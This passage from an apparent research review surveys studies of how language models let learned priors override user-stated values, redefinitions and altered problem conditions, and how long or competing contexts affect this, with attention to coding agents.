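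The strongest current models have almost solved the original task. In *When Local Definitions Are Missing*, Wu and Xiao (2026) tested three recent models on the same 1,244 items. GPT-6-astra followed the new meaning on 99.8 percent of items, GPT-5.6-terra on 95.0 percent and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash on 63.0 percent. When the researchers removed the redefinitions, both GPT models used the usual meaning about 98 percent of the time, so they still had the prior, but the prompt outweighed it.

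Inverse scaling on redefinitions therefore seems limited to earlier models and perhaps to hard calculations. Current models still vary widely, and even a 95 percent success rate would be poor for an agent that has to use a value many times.

### Partial overrides

The tests so far mostly sort answers into those that follow the stated value and those that follow the typical one. A stated value can also influence an answer, but less than it should. In *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Use the Scale They Are Given*, Tan, Feng and colleagues (2026) measured this with models that answer questions about videos.

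A video from a single camera doesn't show how large anything is, because a small object nearby and a large one far away can produce the same pixels. A question about speed in centimetres per second must therefore include a real length, such as the width of a ball. Suppose a billiard ball rolls ten times its own width in a second. If the user says the ball is 6 cm wide, its speed is 60 cm per second, but if the user says 60 cm, the speed in the same video is 600 cm per second. Multiplying every supplied quantity by some factor multiplies the correct answer by the same factor.

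The researchers varied this factor, which they call α, from 0.01 to 100 and recorded each model's answers. They then plotted the logarithm of the answer against the logarithm of α and fitted a straight line. Its slope, s, describes how the answer responds:

answer at α = (answer at α = 1) × αˢ

A faithful model has a slope of 1, and a model that ignores the stated length has a slope of 0. With a slope of 0.7, a tenfold increase in the stated length multiplies the answer by 10^0.7, or about 5.

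If the model answers correctly for an ordinary ball, it will answer about 300 cm per second for the 60 cm ball. The faithful answer is 600 and the typical one is 60. On a logarithmic scale, 300 is 70 percent of the way from the typical answer to the faithful one, so we can read the slope as the weight of the stated length in the model's answer. This is a partial override, because the prior has displaced part of the stated value's effect.

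This makes prior-consistent errors harder to find. An investigator who looks only for answers of 60 would classify 300 as an ordinary mistake. To detect the prior's influence, the investigator has to vary the stated value and check whether the answers change too little.

Across 159 questions, the median slopes of eight models ranged from 0.69 for GLM-4.6V to 0.94 for Gemini 2.5 Flash. GPT-5.1 had a median of 0.71 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a median of 0.86. Model size made no consistent difference. Three versions of Qwen3-VL, with 8, 32 and 235 billion weights, had medians of 0.71, 0.83 and 0.71. Slopes also varied widely between questions. Depending on the model, between 16 and 39 percent of questions had a slope below 0.5.

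Tan and colleagues told the models to trust the supplied values even when they differed from typical magnitudes. A billiard ball 60 cm wide is implausible, but the models were to treat that width as given, much like a parameter.

The slope depended heavily on the scene and the question. These are medians over all eight models:

| Type of question | Slope | Effect of a tenfold change |
|---|---|---|
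| Video with the background removed | 0.93 | 8.5-fold |
| Laboratory recording | 0.89 | 7.8-fold |
| Computer-rendered scene | 0.82 | 6.6-fold |
| Internet footage | 0.42 | 2.6-fold |
| Size of an object, given a speed | 0.64 | 4.4-fold |
| Size of an object, given an acceleration | 0.09 | 1.2-fold |

The stated value had the least effect in everyday footage and when the model had to give an object's size. Both results suggest that a prior competed with the stated value, because everyday objects are easy to recognise and have familiar sizes. When the question gave an acceleration and asked for a size, the models hardly used the acceleration.

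Some of the shortfall may instead come from poor measurement. In a separate check on two models, the researchers rewrote the supplied length in another unit, such as 10 mm for 1 cm. The answers should have stayed the same, but 40 to 58 percent of them changed by more than a factor of two. Errors that large make any single answer unreliable, but they don't easily explain why the slope was so much lower for internet footage than for laboratory recordings, which are also real video.

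The same two models had learned the relevant physics. When asked by what factor an outcome would change, they matched the correct law in 84 and 86 percent of the cases where it should change. When asked for distances in metres, they often gave a different distance after a change that should have had no effect, such as making a sliding block heavier. So a model can predict relative changes correctly and still fail to apply the same rule when it has to give an absolute value.

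This kind of blending is probably less likely when an agent copies "47" into a file, because it writes either that number or another one. Partial overrides seem more likely when the agent has to estimate something from the stated value, such as how long a batch of 500 requests might take.

### Why some studies find obedience and others find stubbornness

Experiments on context-memory conflict, where a passage in the prompt contradicts what a model learned in training, have produced very different results. Jeripity Venkata compares two earlier experiments. Models kept their learned answer about 47 percent of the time in one, and followed the contradicting passage about 96 percent of the time in the other. The passages may account for much of the gap. The first experiment replaced a name in an existing text, which left other details that still fitted the original name, while the second used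 fluent passages written to support the new answer.

Jeripity Venkata explains such differences by distinguishing three regimes. In single-source updating, the model sees a document and a question, and the document's quality matters most. In competitive integration, the model has also recalled its own answer, and the result depends on how firmly it learned that answer. In task-appropriate selection, the prompt specifies which source to use.

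The table shows how often five models adopted a false sentence, such as one naming the wrong director of a film. The first three columns compare obscure facts with well-known ones, judged by Wikipedia page views. In the last column, the prompt told the model to use its own knowledge because the document might contain errors.

| Model | Sentence alone, well-known fact | After own answer, obscure fact | After own answer, well-known fact | Told to use own knowledge |
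|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 99% | 95% | 72% | 8% |
| GPT-5.5 | 99% | 95% | 71% | 6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 97% | 96% | 95% | 12% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 72% | 85% | 54% | 51% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 94% | 64% | 43% | 71% |

For Claude and GPT-5.5, a well-learned fact made little difference until the model's own answer was in the conversation. GPT-5.5 still adopted the false sentence 98 percent of the time when a single message told it what it had previously answered, but 84 percent of the time when its answer appeared as an earlier turn.

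The instruction about which source to use had the largest effect. When told to answer only from the document, all five models adopted the false sentence almost every time. Gemini rarely rejected the false sentence in the earlier conditions but often did when told to use its own knowledge. A low rejection rate can therefore reflect a model's default policy rather than a weak prior.

Sun, Bai and Dredze (2025) show in *Task Matters* that such an instruction isn't always enough. For each of six models, they identified facts that the model asserted consistently across several wordings. They then wrote passages that agreed with the model, contradicted it plausibly or contradicted it absurdly. For a model that attributes the grooves on Mars's moon Phobos to a boulder, the plausible contradiction attributed them to Mars's gravity and the absurd one to a dance party.

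Contradictions had little effect when models only had to copy a sentence from the passage. When they had to answer a question using the passage alone, every model did worse with contradicting passages than with agreeing ones. GPT-5.2 scored about 31 points lower with absurd passages than with agreeing ones. Repeating the passage in the prompt helped on these questions about as much as explaining the contradiction did, or more.

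When the models had to rely on their own knowledge instead, contradictory passages lowered their scores. GPT-5.2 scored 89 percent with an agreeing passage, 34 percent with a plausible contradiction and 72 percent with an absurd one. The ClashEval results would also suggest a larger drop for plausible falsehoods.

The 31-point loss contrasts with the near-perfect obedience that Jeripity Venkata found under a similar instruction, likely because the tasks required different amounts of work. In Jeripity Venkata's study, the sentence contained the answer word for word. Sun and colleagues' models often had to infer the answer from a longer passage, and they had to write an explanation before choosing an option, which left more room for learned knowledge to influence the answer.

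Coding work includes both kinds of task. Writing 47 in a settings file is close to copying. Suppose the agent also has to set an overall deadline that allows three consecutive attempts. The deadline should be at least 141 seconds, but an agent that falls back on 30 seconds per attempt might write 90, and a search for 30 would miss that error.

### Which values models fall back on

The model reverts to its own typical value, which can differ from the textbook one. In the olanzapine example, GPT-4o fell back on 20 mg although the reference source gave 30 mg. Models can also assign high confidence to values that are neither correct nor standard. Without documents, GPT-4o answered 47 percent of the ClashEval questions correctly with an average confidence of 68 percent, and Llama-3 answered 23 percent correctly with an average confidence of 73 percent.

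Wu and Xiao studied cases where a definition is missing from the prompt, as it would be after a compaction that dropped it. In one contract, "Trademarks" meant only the names listed in an exhibit. Given a clause without that definition, GPT-5.6-terra applied the broader everyday meaning and answered wrongly. Such cases show which meaning the model uses by default, but they aren't overrides, because the prompt didn't include the definition.

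The researchers also invented vocabularies for a trading desk and a restaurant group, and gave some common words new meanings. Without the definitions, GPT-6-astra got 36.5 percent of questions about the redefined words wrong, compared with 12.7 percent for invented words and 4.2 percent for words used normally. Redefined words probably caused more errors than invented ones because they already had a typical meaning.

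These errors were hard to detect from the model's behaviour. DeepSeek V4 Flash first answered 229 of 761 questions incorrectly. When the researchers asked each of those 229 questions ten more times, the model gave the same wrong answer every time on 93. For redefined words, its stated confidence was no better than chance at separating wrong answers from right ones. Supplying the original definition raised its overall accuracy from 70 to 97 percent, but asking the model to define the term from memory first raised it only to 71 percent.

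Different models also tend to fail on the same questions. DeepSeek V4 Flash missed 78 percent of the questions that GPT-6-astra missed, compared with the 29 percent expected if their errors were independent. A second model that reviews an agent's work without seeing the user's instruction may therefore accept the typical value the agent substituted.

A researcher can look up the conventional value for π or a drug dose in advance, but a timeout has no textbook value, and the usual choice may differ between programming languages, libraries and models. None of these experiments measures which timeouts, limits or version numbers models tend to use.

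## Experiments with altered versions of familiar problems

The experiments in the last section changed a fact or a number. Other researchers have changed one condition in a problem that is common in training data, so that the well-known solution no longer works. The prior is then a whole method rather than a single value. If a user asks a coding agent to retry failed requests at fixed intervals, for example, the agent may recognise the task and write the usual code, which doubles the wait after each failure.

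### Building and scoring ReasoningTrap

Jang and colleagues use the term reasoning rigidity for cases where a model understands a condition but follows the familiar line of reasoning anyway. Their test set, ReasoningTrap, has 164 altered problems. Of these, 34 come from AIME, an American school mathematics competition, 50 from the hardest level of the MATH500 mathematics test, and 80 from ten classic puzzles.

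GPT-4o-mini wrote five altered versions of each of 220 mathematics problems. A stronger model, o4-mini, checked whether each version was consistent, solvable and different from the original in its solution or answer. A person with mathematical expertise then reviewed the versions that passed, which left only 84 of the 1,100. For the puzzles, the researchers changed or removed a premise so that the answer became obvious. In one, the task is to measure three gallons of water with a set of jugs that includes a three-gallon jug.

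A wrong answer might only mean that the model misread the question. The researchers therefore use a measure called p-pass@1, which ignores runs that showed no sign of understanding the altered condition:

p-pass@1 = (runs that understood the condition and answered correctly) / (runs that understood the condition)

If 80 of 100 runs pass the check for understanding the condition and 32 of those 80 give the right answer, the score is 40 percent. GPT-4o-mini did this check by reading the first 15 paragraphs of each run's working and judging whether any part resembled a step in the correct solution. This is a looser test than asking the tested model to restate the condition.

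### Results with and without long reasoning

The table gives p-pass@1 in percent for pairs of models, with the ordinary model first and the reasoning model second. Each model attempted every question 16 times.

| Pair | Altered AIME | Altered MATH500 | Altered puzzles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B, thinking off → on | 46 → 24 | 55 → 27 | 74 → 38 |
| Qwen3-32B, thinking off → on | 45 → 33 | 51 → 35 | 74 → 38 |
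| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, thinking off → on | 58 → 57 | 42 → 40 | 80 → 66 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, thinking off → on | 59 → 50 | 57 → 56 | 70 → 69 |
| DeepSeek V3 → R1 | 55 → 49 | 61 → 49 | 66 → 52 |
| Qwen2.5-32B → QwQ-32B | 59 → 49 | 56 → 48 | 41 → 39 |
| ChatGPT-4o → o3-mini | 38 → 37 | 43 → 50 | 64 → 59 |
| ChatGPT-4o → o4-mini | 38 → 31 | 43 → 39 | 64 → 56 |

The reasoning model scored lower in 23 of the 24 comparisons, although many of the gaps are within the margin of error. The first four rows are the most direct comparisons because they compare the same model with thinking on and off. With thinking on, Qwen3-32B scored 75 percent on the original AIME problems and 33 percent on the altered ones, so weak mathematical ability doesn't explain its low score on the altered problems.

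But the measure may favour ordinary models. Their answers are short, so the first 15 paragraphs can include the whole solution, and a run that goes wrong is then more likely to be left out of the count. If we count all runs, QwQ-32B solved more of the puzzles than Qwen2.5-32B (38 against 30 percent). The Qwen3 result still holds when all runs are counted, as switching thinking on cut Qwen3-32B's accuracy on the puzzles from 68 to 37 percent.

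The mathematics scores for o4-mini in the table come from its lowest reasoning setting. At the medium setting, it scored 42 percent on altered AIME and 52 percent on altered MATH500, higher than ChatGPT-4o on both.

Some of the items are also faulty, including three of the six mathematics problems printed as samples. In one, the task is to find all x such that (x² + 2x + 1)/(x² − 1) = 2. The answer key lists 3 and −1, but −1 makes the denominator zero, so a model that checks its work and answers 3 gets no credit. The key to another problem lists 1/36 as the smallest value of a fraction that can be as small as 1/84, and the task in the third is to find a minimum that doesn't exist.

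Lee, Kim and Lee (2026) reused ReasoningTrap in *Mitigating Cognitive Inertia in Large Reasoning Models via Latent Spike Steering*, but dropped ambiguous, ill-defined and near-duplicate items, leaving 52 mathematics problems and 33 puzzles. A later and much smaller Qwen3 model, with 4 billion weights, answered 73 percent of those puzzles correctly with its normal reasoning. Flawed items may therefore partly explain why Qwen3-32B scored 37 percent on the full set, though the later model's better training could also explain the difference.

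### How the familiar solution takes over

In the altered rabbit puzzle described earlier, a reasoning model treated "permanently infertile" as temporarily infertile. In the original puzzle, a newborn pair of rabbits is temporarily infertile, then produces a new pair every month. The number of pairs goes 1, 1, 2, 3, 5, 8, where each number after the first two is the sum of the previous two. The model's reading therefore turned the altered puzzle back into the familiar one.

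An ordinary model took the puzzle literally and answered correctly, but the reasoning model dismissed the literal reading as trivial. Two prior expectations may have contributed to the dismissal, one about rabbit puzzles and one that puzzles have difficult answers.

Jang and colleagues call this pattern Interpretation Overload. The model keeps reinterpreting a clear condition and may switch between readings partway through. Of the four routes to a wrong value, this is the one in which the model processes the stated condition but its prior outweighs it.

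A second pattern, Input Distrust, matches the route in which the model rejects what the user wrote as a mistake. In the third, Partial Instruction Attention, the model uses only some of the instructions, usually the last or most prominent ones. This is closest to a failure to retrieve the value, although the prompts are too short for distance to be the cause. The categories overlap, since dismissing a literal meaning as trivial is a mild form of distrust.

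It is unclear which part of reasoning training makes models rigid. One possible cause is training on worked solutions that take one of several possible paths without explaining the choice. In *Why Do Reasoning Models Lose Coverage?*, Nguyen, Shojaee and colleagues (2026) trained small models on such solutions. The models became very confident at these choice points, including when they chose wrongly, and repeated attempts came to solve fewer of the problems. Such training could lead a model to commit early to a familiar method, but the study did not test altered problems.

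### Does the drift grow with length?

To follow the drift within a run, Jang and colleagues split the working into paragraphs and converted each one into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar content. They then compared each paragraph with two reference solutions, one for the original problem and one for the altered version:

contamination ratio = (paragraphs closer to the original solution) / (all paragraphs)

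Accuracy hardly changed while the ratio was below about 40 percent, but fell sharply above that. When reasoning models reached a wrong answer, the ratio rose as they worked through the problem. Ordinary models showed no consistent trend.

This looks like evidence that models drift further the longer they think, but embeddings are an indirect measure. They reflect what a paragraph is about, not whether the model accepts it. A paragraph that mentions the Fibonacci sequence to rule it out could count as contaminated. Also, the correct solution to a trivial puzzle is only a sentence or two long, so almost any detailed calculation may look more like the original solution than the correct one.

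The rise in wrong runs is also partly inevitable, because a run that ends with the Fibonacci answer has to contain the Fibonacci calculation, which comes after the model has read the question. The trend shows where the familiar solution appears, but not that further reasoning caused the error.

Directly changing the amount of reasoning gave mixed results. When the researchers cut off Qwen3-32B's reasoning after 2,000 tokens, its score on the altered AIME problems rose from 33 to 54 percent, while its score on the originals fell from 75 to 31 percent. o4-mini scored better on the altered mathematics problems at both higher reasoning settings than at the lowest one.

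The ReasoningTrap results also don't show whether an agent is less likely to use a stated timeout after two hours of work. The three models that Lee and colleagues tested wrote about 10,000 to 13,000 tokens per altered mathematics problem, all about that problem. In a coding session, far more text can come between the user's message and the place where the value belongs, and much of it is about other things.

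### Has the effect shrunk?

The effect is now small in some of the strongest models when they reason before answering. Without that reasoning, several strong models still failed most altered riddles in 2026.

Later studies also have better controls. Malek, Ge and colleagues (2025), in *Frontier LLMs Still Struggle with Simple Reasoning Tasks*, made small edits to 97 well-known puzzles. One concerns an island with 13 purple, 15 yellow and 17 maroon chameleons. When two chameleons of different colours meet, both turn the third colour. With these numbers they can never all become the same colour, but they can if the number of purple chameleons is changed to 15, because each purple one can then meet a yellow one and both turn maroon.

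OpenAI's o3 solved 88 percent of the original puzzles and 74 percent of the altered ones, while GPT-4o solved 75 and 20 percent. For 64 of the altered puzzles, the researchers added a version with the same logic but new wording, such as football fans in place of chameleons. All nine models tested did better on the reworded versions, with gains ranging from 5 percentage points for o3 to 19 for GPT-4o. These gains are an estimate of how much the familiar wording hurts performance. Models also got many of the reworded puzzles wrong, so familiarity can't explain all the errors.

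Reasoning models generally did better than ordinary models on the altered puzzles, unlike in ReasoningTrap, but most of these comparisons are between models from different generations or developers. The most closely matched pair is Gemini 2.0 Flash and its thinking version. The thinking version solved fewer altered puzzles (36 against 53 percent), but it also solved fewer reworded ones (48 against 70 percent), so the familiar wording lowered its score by 12 points, compared with 17 for the ordinary version.

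*The Riddle Riddle* (Fascendini, McGregor and colleagues, June 2026) compared nine models with 100 people on 30 pairs of riddles. In one original riddle, a cowboy rides into town on Sunday, stays one night and leaves on Sunday. The answer is that Sunday is his horse's name. In the altered version, he leaves on Monday, so no trick is needed. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

| | Original riddles | Altered riddles |
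|---|---|---|
| People | 51 | 81 |
| Average of nine models | 85 | 51 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96 | 86 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 94 | 47 |
| GPT-5.4 | 86 | 43 |
| GPT-4.1 | 89 | 46 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 98 | 35 |

Gemini 3.1 did much better on the altered riddles than Gemini 2.5, but GPT-5.4 did no better than the older GPT-4.1. In 91 percent of their wrong answers to these riddles, the models had looked for a trick.

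The researchers also gave each model the first 40 percent of the words in each original riddle and asked it to continue word for word. The more closely a model could reproduce a riddle, the more often it solved the original and the less often it solved the altered version. This is consistent with a stronger prior being harder to override.

These models answered without extended reasoning, and the prompt asked for one answer with a one-sentence explanation. The comparison with people is also imperfect, because people solved only half of the original problems and many of them probably had no memorised answer to rely on.

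In *Execution-grounded evaluation reveals hidden failures in language-model calculations for environmental science* (August 2026), Ran, Ma and colleagues changed one condition in each of 67 textbook problems. They recorded in advance the wrong answer that the familiar method would give, so that errors consistent with that method would be easy to recognise. One change turned an "east wind", which blows from the east, into an "eastward wind", which blows towards the east. In 8 of 27 runs, models gave the predicted wrong answer, which had the wrong sign.

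Their main measure is how often a model fails an altered problem after solving the original. Reasoning lowered this rate in all four models that they tested both ways:

| Model | Reasoning off | Reasoning on |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 7% | 3% |
| DeepSeek-V4-flash | 21% | 6% |
| Qwen-3.6-27B | 21% | 11% |
| Qwen-3.5-9B | 36% | 29% |

The figures for the strongest models may be too favourable because GPT-5.5 proposed 62 of the 67 altered problems, and the researchers kept only those a strong model could solve. Many of the problems require expert knowledge of when a formula applies, so a model can fail without disregarding a stated condition.

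In another problem, which more closely resembles a user's constraint, models were told to calculate the spread of air pollution with a named set of coefficients. GPT-5.5 with reasoning reported using that set but calculated with a different common one. Ran and colleagues exclude this problem from their analysis of the hardest cases because both sets approximate the same published charts, so the difference may come down to the choice of approximation.

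### Correcting a typo or ignoring a condition?

Models may sometimes be right to answer the familiar problem. Someone who types a famous riddle with one odd detail may have misremembered it and want the standard answer. If this is true of three in four such users, a model that always answers the standard version is right three times out of four.

Models also need to cope with real typing errors. *Legal Reasoning Is Not Lawyering* (2026) reports that adding single-letter typos to legal questions made three models less accurate overall. One of them, GPT-4.1-nano, began several answers with "Likely a typo..." although the prompt asked only for a multiple-choice answer. Other users want errors, as in an *Inverse IFEval* (2025) task that asks for six misspelled adjectives in a passage for a spot-the-error exercise, where correcting the spelling would be a failure.

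Fascendini and colleagues consider a related objection, that looking for a trick is rational because nearly all riddles have one. They reply that the models still fail to check whether a particular riddle needs one. Their reply is convincing for the cowboy who leaves on Monday, because the literal reading makes sense. It is less convincing when the literal reading makes a question pointless, since people rarely ask pointless questions on purpose.

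Telling the model that the change is deliberate is a direct way to separate the two explanations. If the model was correcting a suspected typo, it should then follow the altered condition. When Jang and colleagues added hints of this kind, Qwen3-32B's score on the altered AIME problems rose from 33 percent to between 38 and 45 percent. Suspected typos may therefore explain some of the failures, but the model still scored far below the 75 percent it reached on the original problems. Faulty items probably account for part of the remaining gap.

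A better test would use checked items and vary how much each change looks like a typo. Typing 15 instead of 13 could easily be a typo, but adding "this is not a Tower of Hanoi problem" is clearly deliberate. If models are correcting typos, they should revert to the familiar problem mainly when the change looks like one. If the prior is outweighing the condition, they should revert most on the most familiar problems, even when the change is clearly deliberate. The test should also record whether the model mentions the change.

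## Experiments that vary the length of the context

The prompts in the last two sections were mostly short, but an agent may have several hundred thousand tokens in its context when it writes a timeout. In 2025, Chroma's *Context Rot* reported that 18 models became less reliable as their input grew, even on simple tasks. This result alone doesn't show whether length causes overrides, because the additional errors could be other kinds of mistakes and not substitutions of typical values.

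### Memorised answers in a growing text

*Harnessing the Unseen* (Fu, Shahgir and colleagues, 2025) provides the most direct test. It used names shared by several people. Wang Nan, for instance, is the name of an Olympic table tennis champion, a speed skater, a baseball player and a sports shooter. The researchers asked each model about each name in several wordings and kept only the names for which it gave the same answer every time. Mistral-7B, for example, identified Wang Nan as a table tennis player all five times. This left 300 questions for Mistral-7B and another 300 for Llama-3.1-8B, each with a known memorised answer.

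They then put a passage in the prompt that either agreed with the model's memory (a paragraph about the table tennis player) or conflicted with it (a paragraph about the speed skater). Keeping everything else the same, they added more and more irrelevant text around the passage. They counted answers that matched the passage and answers that matched the competing source, leaving out answers that matched neither.

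Both models gave the passage's answer less often when it conflicted with the answer they had memorised. This gap widened as the text grew, reaching 10 percentage points for Llama-3.1-8B. With conflicting passages, longer text also led the models to give their memorised answers steadily more often, especially Llama, which accepts longer inputs than Mistral. The researchers could identify these as prior-consistent errors because they knew in advance what each model would answer without the passage.

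Fu and colleagues conclude that models rely more on parametric knowledge as the context grows, but a model that simply overlooks the passage more often would produce the same pattern. Suppose it misses the passage in 10 of 100 long prompts and answers from memory each time. It still scores 100 when the passage supports its memorised answer, but 90 when the passage conflicts with it. The result is a 10-point gap and 10 more memorised answers, although the prior is as strong as it was in a short prompt. In the odds calculation from earlier in this report, the context's factor has shrunk while the prior's has stayed the same.

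Another of their tests suggests that overlooked passages may not be the whole explanation. When the prompt contained only irrelevant text, the models ignored it and answered from memory more often as it got longer. These prompts had no passage to overlook, so length itself seems to have made the models rely more on memory. Perhaps a short irrelevant text looks like something the model is supposed to use, and a long one doesn't. For the tests that did include the passage, asking the models to quote it in a separate copy of each prompt would have helped show how often they had missed it.

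The results may not carry over to coding agents. Both models are small and old by current standards, and they answered factual questions rather than following instructions. The questions are also ambiguous, unlike a user's request for a 47-second timeout. "What is Wang Nan's occupation?" could refer to more than one person, and a model that finds one paragraph about a speed skater amid a lot of unrelated text may reasonably assume that the question is about the famous champion.

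*MemConflict* (2026) reports a similar result for systems that store notes from earlier conversations. Longer dialogue histories made the valid memory harder to use, even though the conflict between memories stayed the same. The size of the effect varied between systems. Software in these systems selects which notes the model reads, so it may leave out the valid one before the model can compare it with the others.

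### The cost of better copying

If a long context weakens the influence of a passage, one possible fix is to improve the model's retrieval from long contexts. Fu and colleagues tried this with a method called STRING. Attention depends partly on the distance between two tokens, and very long distances are rare in training. STRING replaces these distances with shorter ones that are common in training, without retraining the model.

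The researchers tested STRING on questions from HotpotQA, a public test in which each question comes with several passages. They sorted the questions into two sets. In the first, the passages supplied the correct answer and the model's memory did not. In the second, the model's memory was correct, but the passages looked relevant and led to a different answer. STRING improved accuracy on the first set and reduced it on the second. It also reduced accuracy when the text was unrelated to the question, because the models took answers from that text instead of the correct ones they had memorised.

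Irrelevant text in a prompt can stop a model from using what it has memorised. Jeripity Venkata describes a 2024 experiment by Cheng and colleagues on six models that could answer certain questions correctly from memory. When the prompt contained other text, relevant or not, the models disregarded the memorised answer in more than 60 percent of cases. An example would be a prompt that asks who directed *The Dark Knight* after a passage about medieval poetry.

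This matters for agents because a user who states one timeout leaves dozens of other settings to the agent's priors. Suppose the agent has to connect to a PostgreSQL database on its usual port, 5432, which the user never mentioned. If a log from another service contains 6432, a model with a stronger tendency to copy is more likely to write 6432. Strengthening copying in general could therefore prevent some overrides of the user's 47 but also lead the model to copy wrong values from irrelevant text. A useful remedy has to increase the influence of the user's message specifically.

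Fu and colleagues also built a test that requires both recall and retrieval. They hid a sentence about an author's favourite thing in a long text, then asked for the favourite thing of the person who wrote a certain book. The model had to recall who wrote the book and then find the sentence about that person. Llama-3.1-8B scored 97 percent on this test, but 74 percent when the text also contained three similar sentences about other people. The much larger Llama-3.1-70B fell similarly, from 96 to 75 percent, while Qwen2.5-72B scored 99 percent with the extra sentences. In the ordinary version of the test, which names the target, Llama-3.1-8B scored 99 percent even with the extra sentences. A model can therefore be almost perfect at finding something it is told to look for, but much worse when it must first work out what to look for.

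### Length against competing text

Longer inputs usually contain more text that resembles the value the model needs. Two recent studies tried to separate the effect of length from the effect of this similar text, and their titles seem to contradict each other.

In *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval*, Du, Tian and colleagues (2025) put up to 30,000 tokens between the facts and the question in short problems. The problems were school mathematics, multiple-choice questions, short programs and sums of three variables from a list of 50. In a separate run, they asked the model to recite the problem word for word. At the greatest length, Llama-3.1-8B recited 970 of 1,000 multiple-choice problems correctly, but its accuracy at solving them was 24 points lower than with short prompts.

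The filler in that experiment was essays, which might have distracted the model, so the researchers replaced them with blank space. Accuracy still fell, even when they put all the blank space first and kept the facts right next to the question, where the drop was as large as 20 points. Finally, they masked the filler, so the model could not attend to it but the facts stayed just as far from the question. With 30,000 masked tokens, Llama's score on the sums dropped from 97 to 47 percent, and Mistral-7B's from 66 to 32 percent.

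In one example, a model stated a value correctly and then failed to use it. The problem set x1 to 100, x2 to the same value as x1, and x3 to x2 plus 46. After 25,000 spaces, the model correctly wrote that x2 equals 100. Three steps later, it wrote that it didn't have the value of x2 and couldn't work out x3.

The scores of larger commercial models fell much less. With blank filler, GPT-4o lost at most 8.5 points on any of the four tasks, and both GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 got every sum right at every length.

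Liu (2026), in *Length Is Cheap, Competition Is Not*, gave five open models with 0.5 to 3 billion weights a simpler task. The text contained a sentence such as "The secret code of the river is 4821", and the model had to complete the same sentence at the end. Liu filled the rest of the text with either neutral material (random numbers, random words or one repeated sentence) or other secret-code sentences.

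With neutral text, Qwen2.5-1.5B was at least 96 percent accurate at lengths up to 32,000 tokens. Three other models did about as well up to 4,000 tokens, but OLMo-2-1B had dropped to 91 percent at 2,000. When secret-code sentences replaced the neutral text, Qwen2.5-1.5B was 11 to 21 percent accurate from 8,000 to 32,000 tokens.

Nearly all of that loss came from sentences that gave the river a different code. In contexts of up to 2,000 tokens, accuracy was 97 to 100 percent without any such sentence and 25 to 52 percent with at least one. Codes for other nouns made hardly any difference. Every competing context of 4,000 tokens or more included a different code for the river, so the effect of codes for other nouns alone is unknown at those lengths.

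The contradictions also make the task unfair. If one sentence gives the river's code as 4821 and another gives it as 7306, the model has no way to tell from the text which is right. Guessing succeeds half the time with one rival and a quarter of the time with three, which is not far from what the models achieved. An agent usually has more reason to follow a user's instruction than the text it competes with, since the instruction comes from the user and says what to do. Liu's experiment shows that contradictions reduce accuracy, but the reduction would probably be smaller for an agent that can tell an instruction from a stray line in a log.

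Liu also measured how much attention the models paid to the correct sentence. Attention explained 35 to 58 percent of the variation in how far the probability of the correct code fell, and length explained 2 to 8 percent. This fits the dilution formula given earlier, in which a few closely competing tokens can receive as much weight as thousands of dissimilar ones. The study didn't change the attention directly, so it can't show that the lost attention caused the errors.

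| | Du and colleagues | Liu |
|---|---|---|
| Task | Solve a problem using facts given earlier | Repeat a code given earlier |
| Models | Two open models with 7 to 8 billion weights, three commercial models | Five open models with 0.5 to 3 billion weights |
| Greatest length | 30,000 tokens | 32,000 tokens, but much less for most models |
| Filler | Essays, blank space, masked text | Neutral text, competing sentences, masked text |
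| Finding the facts | Nearly intact | Intact with neutral text |
| Using the facts | Much worse in the small models | Barely tested |

The two studies largely agree that models could still find what they needed in a long text that didn't contradict it. They disagree mostly about masking. Liu repeated the masked test and also found lower scores on multiple-choice questions, by 11 to 18 points at 30,000 tokens. But masking also lowered Qwen2.5-1.5B's score on the secret-code task by 46 points at 32,000 tokens, while the same filler left unmasked didn't lower it at all. Masking leaves a large empty gap between positions, which doesn't occur in training, so part of the drop that Du and colleagues attribute to length may come from the gap.

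Blank space has a similar problem. On multiple-choice questions, Qwen2.5-1.5B scored 59 percent with no filler, 58 percent with about 4,000 tokens of neutral text and 36 percent with the same amount of blank space. A long run of blanks seems to disturb small models in a way that ordinary text doesn't. The case that length alone hurts performance is therefore weaker than the title suggests, but Liu didn't test visible neutral text on these questions beyond 4,000 tokens and accepts that length may still hurt reasoning.

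For the timeout, this suggests that unrelated test logs do less damage than a single file giving the supplier's timeout as 30. Writing 47 into a settings file is close to Liu's task, while working out a deadline for three attempts is closer to the problems Du and colleagues used and is probably more sensitive to length.

Neither study included a prior that favoured a particular wrong answer. A model has no usual code for a river, and there was no typical value for the wrong sums to match. Such a prior did exist in the experiment by Fu and colleagues, where irrelevant text alone made errors more common. One explanation is that a prior acts like a competing statement that is always in the context, even when nobody has written it there. If so, padding may increase errors for a value that has a familiar alternative but not for an arbitrary code. The models and context lengths in these studies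 differ too much to settle this. A direct test would give the same model both kinds of question with the same padding.

A test in *The Cost of Compression* (2026) also fits the idea that content matters more than length. Models read a list of facts and answered a question about a fact near the middle, with the question worded differently from the text. Errors rose with the number of facts. Competition among the facts could explain this, but so could length, since longer lists normally make longer prompts.

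In *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability*, Serval (2026) had Qwen3-8B keep a ledger for 400 steps, with a counter that it had to increase by one at each step. The counter stayed correct through all 8,000 steps of 20 runs, even as the context grew. Serval then inserted a block of irrelevant text and invented record codes before each new record, and the counter went wrong in all 20 runs. The block made the prompt only 14 percent longer at step 100, but irrelevant text right before the next answer did more harm than hundreds of earlier steps.

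In another test, Serval added 10 to one of the counter values the model had written. In all 20 runs, the model continued from the wrong number, though it could have found the right one by counting the records. This fits the earlier point that one stray 30 makes another more likely, but it isn't an override, because a counter has no typical value.

### Where in the context the value stands

The neglect of the middle mentioned earlier occurs in long contexts. In *Lost-in-the-Later*, Tao, Hiatt and colleagues (2025) found a different effect of position in much shorter texts. They gave six models up to 50 sentences from a Wikipedia article, then asked them to use this information to describe the topic. Software split each response into single facts and checked which followed from the sentences supplied.

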